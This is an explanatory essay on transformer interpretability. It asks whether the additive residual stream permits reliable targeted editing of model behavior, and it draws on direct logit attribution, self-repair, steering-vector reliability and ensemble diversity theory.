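# Can the additive structure of the residual stream make targeted behavior editing reliable?

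## How a transformer's output is a sum, and what a reliable edit must do

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all such models are transformers, in which layers process the text one after another and each adds its result to a shared running total. Developers sometimes want to change one thing a trained model does, such as a false fact it repeats or a tendency to produce insults, without retraining the whole network or disturbing anything else. A targeted edit is a lasting change to a few weights or components made for that purpose. The running total makes such edits look feasible, because removing one term from a sum leaves the other terms unchanged. It is less clear whether this works in trained transformers, and the first difficulty is how the terms are computed.

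### From tokens to a running total

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers called its embedding. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how current models process these vectors. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer then updates the stream through two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear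 function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce the vector it adds to the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector (roughly, divides it by its own size) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by *g*, the first token is e^*g* times as probable as the second.

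The practice of treating a transformer's output as one long sum goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They also showed that each layer's contribution to the sum can be split further. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the resulting vectors gives exactly the same output. The output of an MLP layer likewise splits into one vector per neuron.

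The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so two components can write in directions that do not overlap. But Elhage and colleagues pointed out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, so some of those outputs must overlap. The fact that components add up therefore does not guarantee that they are separable, meaning that one could change a component with a predictable effect on one behavior and little effect on others.

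### Direct contributions

Write *e* for the embedding at the last position and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ for the vectors that the *n* components add there. The final state of the stream is

*x* = *e* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Let *u*(*t*) be the vector by which the unembedding matrix scores token *t*, and let ρ be the scale by which the final normalization divides. In most recent models ρ is the root mean square of the entries of *x*. Then

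logit(*t*) = *u*(*t*)·*x* / ρ = [*u*(*t*)·*e* + *u*(*t*)·*c*₁ + … + *u*(*t*)·*c*ₙ] / ρ

The term *u*(*t*)·*c*ᵢ / ρ is the direct contribution of component *i* to token *t*. This is the amount the component's own output adds to the token's score when ρ is held at its value in the intact run.

This is an identity, and it holds in real models up to rounding. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked it on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The model's task was to label sentences with made-up words after seeing a dozen examples. They measured the logit gap between the right and wrong labels in nats, where a gap of 1 means the right label is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the wrong one. The direct contributions added up to the model's actual gap with a mean error of 0.045 nats. The gap averaged 0.68 nats. The attention heads in the last six layers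 contributed 0.66, the heads in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11.

A made-up example shows how to use such an account to plan an edit. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the two candidates for the next word are Paris and Rome. Only three components write anything relevant, the embedding adds nothing to either score, and the scale ρ is 2.0. The direct contributions are as follows.

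| Component | Paris | Rome | Gap (Paris minus Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Middle MLP layer | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Late MLP layer | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |

Paris is about 7.4 times as probable as Rome. If we set the attention head's output to zero and no other component's output changes, the logit gap falls by 2.5, from 2.0 to −0.5. We would then expect from the sum that Rome is about 1.6 times as probable as Paris.

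### Why the forecast can miss

Two things in the example do change when the head is removed. The first is the scale. The head's vector was a large part of *x*, so removing it makes *x* shorter and lowers ρ, say from 2.0 to 1.6. Every remaining contribution grows by a quarter, and the gap moves from −0.5 to about −0.6. A change of scale can change the size of a gap but not its sign.

The late MLP layer can cause a larger error in the forecast. Its input is the running total, which no longer contains what the head wrote. Suppose the layer pushed toward Rome only because the head pushed so hard toward Paris, and it writes nothing once the head is removed. The gap is then +0.5 at the old scale and about +0.6 at the new one. Paris still wins, so the forecast had the wrong sign. The head's direct contribution to the gap was 2.5, but its total effect, which is the change in the output when later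 components can respond to its removal, was about 1.4.

Both effects are large enough to matter in real models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the scale. For every attention head of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, they calculated the head's direct contribution to the logit at the stored scale. They then subtracted the head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalization, and measured the change in the logit. No later component could respond to the subtraction, but the two numbers still differed, on average, by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of the model in which a fixed number replaced the varying scale. This eliminated the discrepancy and made the model's predictions only slightly worse. Few people use models modified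 in this way, though, so an editor normally has to accept the error.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later components respond when a layer is ablated. It compared the direct and total effects of each layer in a seven-billion-parameter model. To measure the total effect, the researchers replaced a layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the rest of the model run. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer removes what it writes and may also break whatever depends on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly. Later components were compensating for part of what was removed, which is called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces self-repair to components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model.

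Conversely, a component can matter a great deal while writing little directly to the logits. In the labeling task, Gao and Gao found about ninety heads that collect the right label from the examples, and a later band of heads that turns the result into logits. Replacing the outputs of twenty of the collecting heads with their outputs on a prompt calling for the other answer produced 60% of the full difference between the two prompts. Most of the answer had been attributed to the later band because direct contributions are assigned to the last component that writes something, even if it originated elsewhere.

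The same paper also tested the kind of prediction an editor would need. By its arithmetic, removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the late band should have reduced performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured reduction was 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.56 to an improvement of 0.24, which the paper counts as weak support. Its account matched the intact model to within 0.05 nats but could not confidently predict the effect of removing part of the model.

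### An additive stream is not a linear one

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", and many researchers have since taken linearity as a reason to trust methods that add or subtract vectors. The computer scientist John Hewitt objects to this in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking what the stream is supposed to be linear in.

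The stream at a late layer is a linear combination of everything earlier layers wrote, with every weight equal to 1. Suppose we add a steering vector *v* to the stream at a middle layer while the model runs, in order to shift its behavior. Every later layer then receives a different input and writes something different, and these differences pass through the nonlinear function in the MLP layers, through normalization, and through attention to other positions. The late state is still a sum with all weights equal to 1, but many of its terms have changed, so it does not simply shift by *v* or by some simple function of *v*. Hewitt adds that a network with no residual connections is linear in this same empty sense, since one can write its current state as a sum with weight 1 on the latest layer and weight 0 on all the others.

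His argument is hard to fault mathematically, and it is closer to the original paper than the dispute over one word suggests. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied toy models without MLP layers, and they said that linearity does not carry through an MLP's nonlinear function. They also set normalization aside, treating it as a variable reweighting of the terms. Even in the toy models, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens only if one freezes the attention weights at recorded values.

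Hewitt grants that adding vectors to the residual stream often shifts high-level behavior in roughly the intended way. He suggests that training may favor functions that use the additive flow, because residual connections make those functions easy to learn. He also accepts that the logits depend linearly on the last layer's normalized state. But he says the architecture guarantees only this linear dependence, so an editing method has to be judged by its results.

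### What would count as reliable

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out three tests used in research on knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model. Reliability requires the edited model to give the new output on the input in question. Generalizability requires it to give that output when the input is phrased differently, and locality requires its outputs on unrelated inputs to stay the same. Reliability in this sense is much weaker than what an engineer would mean by the word.

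The tests for editing facts also apply to editing behaviors. An edit against insults should stop the model from producing them, even when the user rewords the request, and should not change the model's arithmetic or its tone on other topics. A reliable edit must also meet two more requirements, one based on how people use models and one on the purpose of editing.

One requirement is that the edit lasts. Developers keep training their models and may edit them again, but most studies test an edit only once, right after making it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, 1,000 factual edits made with a method called AlphaEdit had a success rate of 93%. The rate fell to 50% after light fine-tuning on commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts. In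 GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, the same kind of edits still had a success rate of about 99% after full fine-tuning. An edit's initial success is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will last.

The other requirement is that we can predict the size of an edit's effect before making it. Otherwise, we have to try each edit and then check for damage, and the residual sum only helps us choose where to try. The evidence from steering vectors is mixed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors built from seven types of training prompt all moved the model the intended way on average, but 29% to 43% of individual test cases moved the opposite way. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives more reason for hope about average effects. It uses about 128,000 generated texts per model to build a table of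 how steering each of 67 behaviors changes all the others. Tables built from two separate sets of prompts agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.86, and the table is regular enough to make side effects predictable before steering. These forecasts require extensive prior measurement of the model's behavior, and the residual sum alone would not provide them.

A reliable edit must change the target behavior, still work when the prompt is reworded, leave other behavior unchanged, survive further edits and training, and have an effect whose size we can predict before making the edit.

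### The argument in three steps

The case for getting such edits out of the residual sum needs three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The first claim is that training separates the parts, although the formula for *x* would also allow a model to spread every behavior thinly over every component. The hope that training separates them comes partly from the theory of ensembles. An ensemble is a set of predictors whose outputs are averaged or summed into one prediction, and diversity among its members lowers the joint error. Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer transformer without MLPs as an ensemble of simple predictors, and *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) treats the layers of full-size models similarly. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that transformer components take each other's outputs as input, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble.

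The second claim is that we can find which components produce a given behavior. The main tools for this are direct contributions and ablations, which can identify different heads, as they did in the labeling task.

The third claim is that one can edit the located parts safely. Researchers often merge this with the second claim. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026) write that teams usually find a site, show that intervening there changes the behavior, and take this as proof that they found the right site. They tested the two claims separately by applying one procedure to sign errors in mathematics (writing a plus for a minus, or the reverse) in five open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. In all five, the late layers wrote the wrong sign in most cases. Subtracting a single direction from the stream then reversed 13 of 14 new errors of one type in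 Llama 3.3 70B. The same subtraction reversed almost none in Phi-4, where the site was at least as clear, because about 15 layers each wrote the sign redundantly and by a wide margin.

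## What happens when ensemble members are trained together

Ensemble theory was first developed for models that are trained separately and then combined. Disagreement among such models usually means that they make different mistakes. The components of a transformer are trained jointly to reduce the error of their combined output, so they can also disagree in another way, by making individual errors that cancel. Deleting one of two such components leaves the other's error in the output.

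### An identity for squared error

Suppose *M* members each predict a number whose true value is *y*. Member *i* outputs *f*ᵢ, and the ensemble outputs the mean, *f̄*. Each member's error is its distance from the ensemble plus the ensemble's distance from the target:

*f*ᵢ − *y* = (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *y*)

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term contains the average of *f*ᵢ − *f̄*, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. This leaves

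mean of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² = mean of (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)² + (*f̄* − *y*)²

The first term on the right is the diversity, so

ensemble error = average member error − diversity

Krogh and Vedelsby derived this identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) for any positive weights that sum to one. Diversity cannot be negative, so an ensemble is never worse than its average member, though it can be worse than its best one. The diversity term does not include the target *y*, so one can measure diversity without knowing the right answers.

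Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that members should disagree as much as possible without increasing their individual errors. This is hard to achieve. They tried to create disagreement by withholding different training examples from each of five small networks. Withholding 40 of 200 examples gave the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

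Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, explain the difficulty with a second decomposition, which averages over possible training runs:

expected ensemble error = bias² + (1/*M*) · variance + (1 − 1/*M*) · covariance

Here bias is the average gap between the members' expected outputs and the target. Variance is how much a member's output changes from one training run to another, and covariance is how much pairs of members change together. In a large ensemble the variance term almost vanishes, but the covariance term remains. Covariance can be negative if one member's output tends to be high when another's is low. Brown and colleagues showed that expected diversity and average member error both include the same quantity, which is the members' average variance plus the spread of their expected outputs. Subtracting diversity from average error cancels this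 quantity, so an ensemble can become more diverse without its error falling.

### From squared error to logits

The usual error measure for a language model is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A similar identity holds if the ensemble averages its members' scores before applying the softmax. Let *q*ᵢ be member *i*'s probabilities and *q̄* the softmax of the average scores. Then

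−log *q̄*(*y*) = mean of [−log *q*ᵢ(*y*)] − mean of KL(*q̄* ‖ *q*ᵢ)

The last term is the diversity. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*q̄*/*q*ᵢ) over tokens drawn from *q̄*, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of a softmax probability is the token's score minus a normalizing constant that is the same for all tokens. The average of log *q*ᵢ(*t*) over the members is therefore the average score of token *t* minus the average of their constants. Log *q̄*(*t*) is the same average score minus a different constant. The difference between the two is the same for every token, so it equals its average under *q̄*, which is the mean KL divergence.

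*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version that covers both squared error and cross-entropy. An ensemble that averages probabilities instead of scores still does at least as well as its average member, but the size of the advantage depends on which label is correct.

A transformer's logits fit the version with averaged scores. Let *L* be the number of components, counting the embedding, and let **u**ᵢ be the vector of component *i*'s direct contributions to all the tokens' scores. The logits are the sum of the **u**ᵢ, which is also the average of the vectors *L*·**u**ᵢ. If we treat softmax(*L*·**u**ᵢ) as the prediction of member *i*, the identity holds exactly.

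The factor *L* can give individual members very large errors. Suppose a model has 64 components, only two tokens are in play, and one component favors the wrong token by half a logit. As a member, that component favors the wrong token by 32 logits, and its cross-entropy is about 32 nats. The full model may still be nearly certain of the right answer. In that case, average member error and diversity will both be very large and almost equal, which is a problem for measuring diversity in a language model. Many other splits would also produce the same output. We could add any vector to one component's contribution and subtract it from another's, which would change the diversity but not the logits.

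### Two ensembles with the same diversity

An editor cannot tell from diversity what is safe to delete, as a small example shows. Two ensembles have two members each, the target is always 10, and inputs come in two equally common kinds. In the specialized ensemble, the members output 20 and 0 on the first kind of input and 0 and 20 on the second. In the constant ensemble, they output 20 and 0 on both.

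Every member is off by 10 on every input, so the average member error is 100 in both ensembles. Every member is also 10 away from the ensemble's mean, so the diversity is 100 and the ensemble error is 100 − 100 = 0. If we delete the first member's output from the sum, we still divide by two, because deleting a term from a residual sum does not scale up the others (apart from the effect of the final normalization).

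| Ensemble | Kind of input | Members' outputs | Output after deletion | Error after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | First | 20 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Specialized | Second | 0 and 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Constant | First | 20 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Constant | Second | 20 and 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the first kind of input triggered an unwanted behavior, deleting the first member of the specialized ensemble would be a clean edit. The same deletion in the constant ensemble would ruin the output on every input. Diversity is 100 in both cases because it measures how far apart the members are on each input, not whether the same member always gives the high output.

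Diversity can also rise while separability gets worse. If the members of the constant ensemble output 30 and −10, the ensemble is still exactly right and the diversity is 400, but deleting either member now makes the output wrong on every input.

### What joint training rewards

Which of the two ensembles should we expect from training? Suppose each member trains independently on its own error, ½(*f*ᵢ − *y*)². The gradient of this error with respect to the member's output is *f*ᵢ − *y*, so training moves each member toward the target. Under joint training the error is ½(*f̄* − *y*)², and the gradient is (*f̄* − *y*)/*M*, which is the same for every member. Brown and colleagues also considered mixtures of the two. If β is the weight on joint training, the gradient for member *i* is proportional to

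(*f̄* − *y*) + (1 − β)(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

The first term corrects the ensemble and is the same for every member. The second pulls member *i* back toward the others, with full strength at β = 0, a tenth of that at β = 0.9, and none at β = 1.

Suppose two members start at 14 and 0 with a target of 10. Independent training moves both to 10. Joint training starts from their mean of 7 and raises both outputs, stopping at 17 and 3 if both move equally easily. Each member is still off by 7, but neither receives any further gradient because the mean is correct. The specialized and constant ensembles above would also receive no gradient. The joint error depends only on the mean, so training on it does not push members to be accurate alone or to confine their work to one kind of input.

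The same holds for cross-entropy with summed scores. For every component, the gradient with respect to its contribution to the score of token *t* is *q̄*(*t*), minus 1 if *t* is the correct token. The components' weights still change by different amounts, because each component's output depends on its weights in a different way.

Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) express this in terms of curvature in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*. They studied ensembles with averaged logits and the same mixture of objectives (they write λ for β). For members that each output a single score, they calculated the curvature of the error around its minimum. The curvature is proportional to 1 − β in directions that change the members but not their average. Under fully joint training (β = 1), the error surface is flat in those directions, so the members can drift along them without changing the training error.

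The algebra shows that offsets that cancel do not affect the joint training loss, but it does not show that training will produce such offsets or that they will be large.

### The evidence for learner collusion

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, looked for such offsets in trained networks. "Learner collusion" is their name for members that bias their outputs in opposing directions, so that the biases inflate diversity and cancel in the ensemble. (The word is a metaphor, since the members are separate networks that only share an error signal.) To move gradually between the two ways of training, they minimized

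(1 − β) · average member error + β · ensemble error

By the identity, this equals average member error minus β times diversity. Independent training is β = 0 and joint training is β = 1. They also proved that, for any error measure that can grow without limit, the objective has no minimum when β is above 1, because members can keep lowering it by moving apart.

They first compared the two extremes on ImageNet, a large benchmark for classifying photographs. Five copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. Both figures measure the accuracy of the combined prediction, which is what joint training optimizes. Independent training won for all eight network designs, by margins from 4.2 percentage points (three copies of ResNet-34) to 13.6 (five copies of SqueezeNet). For example, three copies of MobileViT, a vision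 transformer, reached 61.29% when trained independently and 54.69% when trained jointly.

The ImageNet ensembles averaged probabilities, so they match a residual sum less closely than ensembles that average scores, and their members do not receive identical gradients. Jeffares and colleagues averaged scores instead on the smaller image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and joint training again did markedly worse. They used the comparison to reject an older explanation that blamed the failure on identical gradients. Joint training also fails when the gradients differ, and even with identical gradients, a perfect optimizer would still find the lowest ensemble error on the training data. Identical gradients can explain why offsets persist once they exist, but something else must cause the loss of accuracy. Jeffares and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because the gap between training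 and test error was larger under joint training on both CIFAR benchmarks. Diversity also rose early in those joint runs, before the individual members had become accurate, so it did not come only from the random starting weights.

The tests that matter most for editing used much smaller models. The researchers trained ensembles of 5 to 20 networks, each with one to three hidden layers of 10 to 30 neurons, on four tables of data, for tasks including predicting the weather and estimating the age of abalone. They repeated the training ten times for each of eleven values of β and made three measurements on test data.

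Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. This may be because, in the gradient formula, the pull toward the other members weakens in proportion to 1 − β and reaches zero only at β = 1.

They then subtracted from each member its average deviation from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. In the example, this would reduce the diversity of the constant ensemble from 100 to 0 and leave that of the specialized ensemble at 100. In the jointly trained networks at β = 1, it typically removed about half of the diversity, so about half was useless. The rest varied with the input, but the test cannot distinguish real specialization from cancellation that depends on the input.

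Finally, they deleted 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, 100 times for each ensemble. The error rose sharply near β = 1 but changed little at lower values. This is direct evidence that jointly trained members depend on one another, at least in small networks.

Cancellation need not make the intact ensemble worse. On a data set about Facebook posts, diversity rose near β = 1 as it did elsewhere, but test error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues think a single feature carried almost all the information in that data, so the ensemble had little real diversity to lose. A model that is accurate as a whole can still contain parts that an editor cannot safely remove.

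### Weak members and strong members

The comparison with transformers depends on how capable each member is alone, because an attention head cannot write a sentence by itself the way ResNet-18 can classify photographs. Webb and colleagues tested both members that are capable alone and members that are not. In one experiment, they divided about 815,000 parameters among 256 networks with four hidden neurons each and trained them to recognize items of clothing. The ensemble's error rate was 16.3% when the networks were trained independently. With β = 0.95 it fell to 10.3%, nearly matching the 10.2% of a single large network with the same number of parameters, and fully joint training did almost as well.

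The result reversed with strong members. Four copies of a large image network, DenseNet, had an error rate of 17.8% on CIFAR-100 after independent training and 22.1% after joint training. In the joint runs, one member did well by itself while the rest did badly, and the member that led after three passes through the data always ended up dominating. Once that member had reduced the shared error, the others had little gradient left to learn from.

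Transformer components resemble the tiny networks more than the DenseNets. Joint training presumably makes the tiny networks divide the task among themselves, since 256 of them trained together can nearly learn it, while one network of four neurons cannot. But it also makes them depend on one another. When Webb and colleagues dropped random members of the 256-network ensemble at test time, accuracy fell quickly after fully joint training. The ensemble was robust after independent training, but largely because its members were redundant. With β = 0.99, the full ensemble was as accurate as after joint training, and it kept that accuracy with more than half of its members missing.

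A 1% weight on individual accuracy was therefore enough to remove most of the dependence. This is encouraging for engineers who want fault-tolerant ensembles, but less encouraging for people who want to edit behavior. If a model works equally well with half of its members missing, deleting one member will not remove a behavior. Targeted editing requires members that the model needs for only a few inputs, and neither independent nor joint training optimizes for that.

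Explicitly rewarding diversity does not fill the gap. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers. Training for more diversity helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, where discouraging diversity was often harmless. Most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct, so the members of an ensemble can disagree about those only if some members become worse. Wood and colleagues likewise argue that diversity trades off against the members' own errors, and that researchers should stop trying to maximize it. In their experiment on handwritten digits, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden neurons was more diverse but less accurate than an ensemble of networks with 100.

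### From separate networks to transformer components

The members in all these experiments were separate networks that received only the input. Webb and colleagues left open whether their findings also apply to branches inside a single network. The components of a transformer are even less separate than branches, because each one receives the output of earlier ones. This changes the argument in two ways.

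When components are trained together, all their outputs at the position where the model makes its prediction receive the same gradient through the final sum. All but the last component also receive a gradient through the later components that read their outputs. This second gradient differs between components and trains each one to write something that later components can use. It could well lead to specialization, but of a kind that makes later components depend on earlier ones.

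The second change is that cancelling vectors can now affect the layers between them. Suppose that an early layer writes a vector **v** and a late layer writes −**v**. The final logits do not change, as in the constant ensemble, but every layer in between now has **v** in its input. If **v** is useless there, training puts some pressure on the model to remove it. If the middle layers use **v**, the late layer removes it after they have used it. Deleting the early layer then deprives the middle layers of **v** and leaves the late layer's −**v** with nothing to cancel. A late component can also read how strongly an earlier one wrote and oppose it in proportion, as the counterweights behind self-repair do. This opposition changes with the input, so subtracting constant offsets would not reveal all of it.

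Two common training techniques might limit cancellation. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero during training, and weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The effect of dropout is easy to calculate if it removes whole components. Let two components contribute *a* and *b* to a sum whose target is 10. In each training step, keep each one with probability ½ and double whatever is kept, so that the average sum stays the same. The expected squared error is

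(*a* + *b* − 10)² + *a*² + *b*²

When two contributions sum to 10, the penalty is 250 if they are 15 and −5, 100 if they are 10 and 0, and 50 if they are 5 and 5. Dropout of this kind therefore discourages cancellation. But the specialized ensemble in the example contributes 10 and 0 on one kind of input and 0 and 10 on the other, so its penalty is also 100, twice that of an even split. The penalty favors redundant members that all do the same thing.

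Jeffares and colleagues tried this remedy on ResNet-18 ensembles, dropping up to 60% of the members from each training batch. Diversity fell considerably, which suggests less collusion. The ensemble did not become more accurate, because each member was weaker after training on fewer batches.

Weight decay is harder to analyze because it acts on weights, not outputs. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, link diversity to a model's effective capacity and describe it as a form of inverse regularization. Since weight decay is a form of regularization, one would expect it to work against inflated diversity. But a large constant offset may need only a single weight, which adds little to the penalty, while copying a skill into every component needs many. Weight decay might therefore allow some cancellation while favoring specialization over redundancy.

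Joint training was still the worst option in all the experiments where Jeffares and colleagues used ordinary amounts of weight decay or dropout. They used weight decay with ResNets on CIFAR, and dropout in two other families of image networks, at rates of 10% in one and 30% to 50% in most layers of the other. These experiments measured accuracy and did not compare the amount of cancellation with and without weight decay. The ensemble members were also image classifiers that could each do the whole task alone, so the amount of cancellation in a language model has to be measured in the language model itself.

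## Measuring a language model's layers as an ensemble

The comparison between layers and ensemble members predates the transformer and began with residual networks for image recognition, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tried to explain why deleting a layer from such a network does so little harm.

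### A network as a collection of paths

Call the input *y*₀ and let block *i* compute a function *f*ᵢ. After two blocks the state is

*y*₂ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀))

Information can pass through each block or skip it, so there are four paths through two blocks and 2ⁿ paths through *n* blocks. Veit and colleagues proposed that these paths behave like members of an ensemble.

Their main test network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and classified small photographs from CIFAR-10. Deleting any one block without retraining barely changed the error, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. They then deleted several blocks at random and, separately, swapped random pairs of blocks. In both tests the error rose smoothly with the amount of damage, as one would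 expect of an ensemble that loses members. But the error rose from about 6% of images in the intact network to about 20% after ten deletions, and performance dropped severely after twenty.

Training did not seem to need all the blocks at once either. A network trained on a random 23 of its 54 blocks in each batch had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% after ordinary training. The researchers also tried stochastic depth, an existing technique that skips random blocks during training. This made the network only slightly more tolerant of deletions, so ordinary training had already produced most of that tolerance.

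The theory's weak point is the idea that each path makes its own contribution. In the published NIPS 2016 reviews, one reviewer objected that the output is a sum over 2ⁿ paths only if every *f*ᵢ is linear. For example, suppose *y*₀ is 1, the first block writes 1, and the second block writes the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or zero otherwise. Each of the two paths into the second block carries 1, which alone would produce zero. Together they carry 2, so the block writes 0.5, which cannot be attributed to either path alone. For nonlinear blocks, the exact sum has only *n* + 1 terms, the input and one output per block. These correspond to the terms of the residual sum in a transformer.

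Dherin and Munn (2025) have since derived an explicit formula that supports the ensemble view. In *On residual network depth*, they prove that adding depth is equivalent to enlarging the implicit ensemble. But editing a model's behavior requires knowing what the ensemble's members do, which cannot be determined from its size.

Another reviewer had a simpler explanation for the deletion results. Each block's output might be small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs, as the reviewer had found in experiments on similar networks. The reviewer also warned that the ensemble could be an "echo chamber" in which every member votes the same way, and said the paper hadn't ruled this out. Veit and colleagues softened their claim from "are ensembles" to "behave like ensembles".

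### Splitting a language model's error into bias and diversity

*Diversity of Transformer Layers* applies the diversity identity to language models. It treats the embedding, each attention layer and each MLP layer as a separate member, so a model with 32 transformer layers has 65 members. Each member's prediction is its direct contribution to the logits. The paper calls the average member error "bias", so the model's error is bias minus diversity. Both terms are averages over members, so one can split each into contributions from the embedding, the attention layers and the MLP layers.

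The researchers measured these quantities in 16 open models, from MobileLLM with 125 million parameters to Phi-4 with 14.7 billion, including several versions of Llama and Mistral. They used up to 2,000 examples from each of eight tasks, such as assigning news articles to topics, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In each task, the models could choose only among a few fixed answers.

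The overall error correlated strongly with accuracy. Bias and diversity correlated with it only moderately, and the pattern varied by task. The researchers infer that a model changes the roles of its layers to suit the task, but the correlations would also differ if the layers kept the same roles and some roles mattered more for certain tasks.

MLP layers accounted for most of the diversity, although their share varied between models. Attention and MLP layers contributed to bias roughly in proportion to their number. The paper takes the low diversity of attention as support for earlier findings that many attention heads are unnecessary. But the measure counts only direct contributions, so the heads that collected the right label in Gao and Gao's task would look unimportant. It also squares each deviation, so a component that writes large vectors can dominate the total without being specialized.

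### Layer sharing and the limits of the score

The most direct test of whether diversity helps compares two small models. MobileLLM-125M has 61 components. A second version uses each layer's weights twice, which gives it 121 components with the same number of parameters.

| MobileLLM-125M | Diversity | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 12.2 | 46.3% | 23.0 |
| Shared layers | 1.8 | 45.6% | 23.1 |

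The paper attributes the small gain from the extra layers to their low diversity. However, the whole difference in accuracy comes from one task, recognizing duplicate questions, where the model with separate layers scored 43.8% and the model with shared layers scored 34.8%. On the other seven tasks, the model with shared layers was slightly better on average, at 47.2% against 46.7%. With 350 million parameters, the overall gap was wider, at 46.0% for separate layers and 44.3% for shared layers. But the 350-million-parameter model with separate layers was no more accurate than the 125-million-parameter one, despite being more diverse (15.5 against 12.2). In these models, most of the diversity could disappear with little effect on accuracy.

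The numbers in the table also do not satisfy the identity, because average bias in the first model was 23.3, and 23.3 − 12.2 is not 23.0. They don't match because the researchers calculated error and bias from probabilities, but apparently calculated diversity from raw logits. They used probabilities because nobody knows the "true" logits, since infinitely many sets of logits give the same probabilities.

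This substitution causes another problem because the error formula averages the components' logits, instead of summing them, before it applies the softmax. If the sum favors one of two answers by 3 logits, the model gives that answer a probability of 95%. Averaging divides the gap by 61, which reduces the probability to 51%. This would explain why the small models' errors are 25.0 for most tasks with two answers and about 18.7 for those with four, almost exactly the errors of a model that gives every answer the same probability.

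A better implementation could fix these problems with one paper's calculations, but the identity itself has deeper problems. It holds for any split of the logits, even a random one. It also compares each component with the complete answer, as if the component had to produce that answer alone. An attention layer that only copies a name from earlier in the text counts as inaccurate on every prompt that doesn't call for copying a name, even if it should write nothing there.

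The paper's claim that extra layers help only when they are diverse rests on a separate argument from information theory. The argument considers how much the components jointly reveal about the correct answer. It proves that each added component contributes less information than the one before, provided the components' outputs are independent once the answer is known. Layers that use each other's outputs are unlikely to meet that condition, and the researchers interpret lower accuracy in some deeper models as evidence of dependence. They also state that adding a component can reduce the joint information, which is wrong because a predictor can always ignore an extra input. Accuracy did show diminishing returns to depth in the models with at least a billion parameters, but those models also differed in width and training data.

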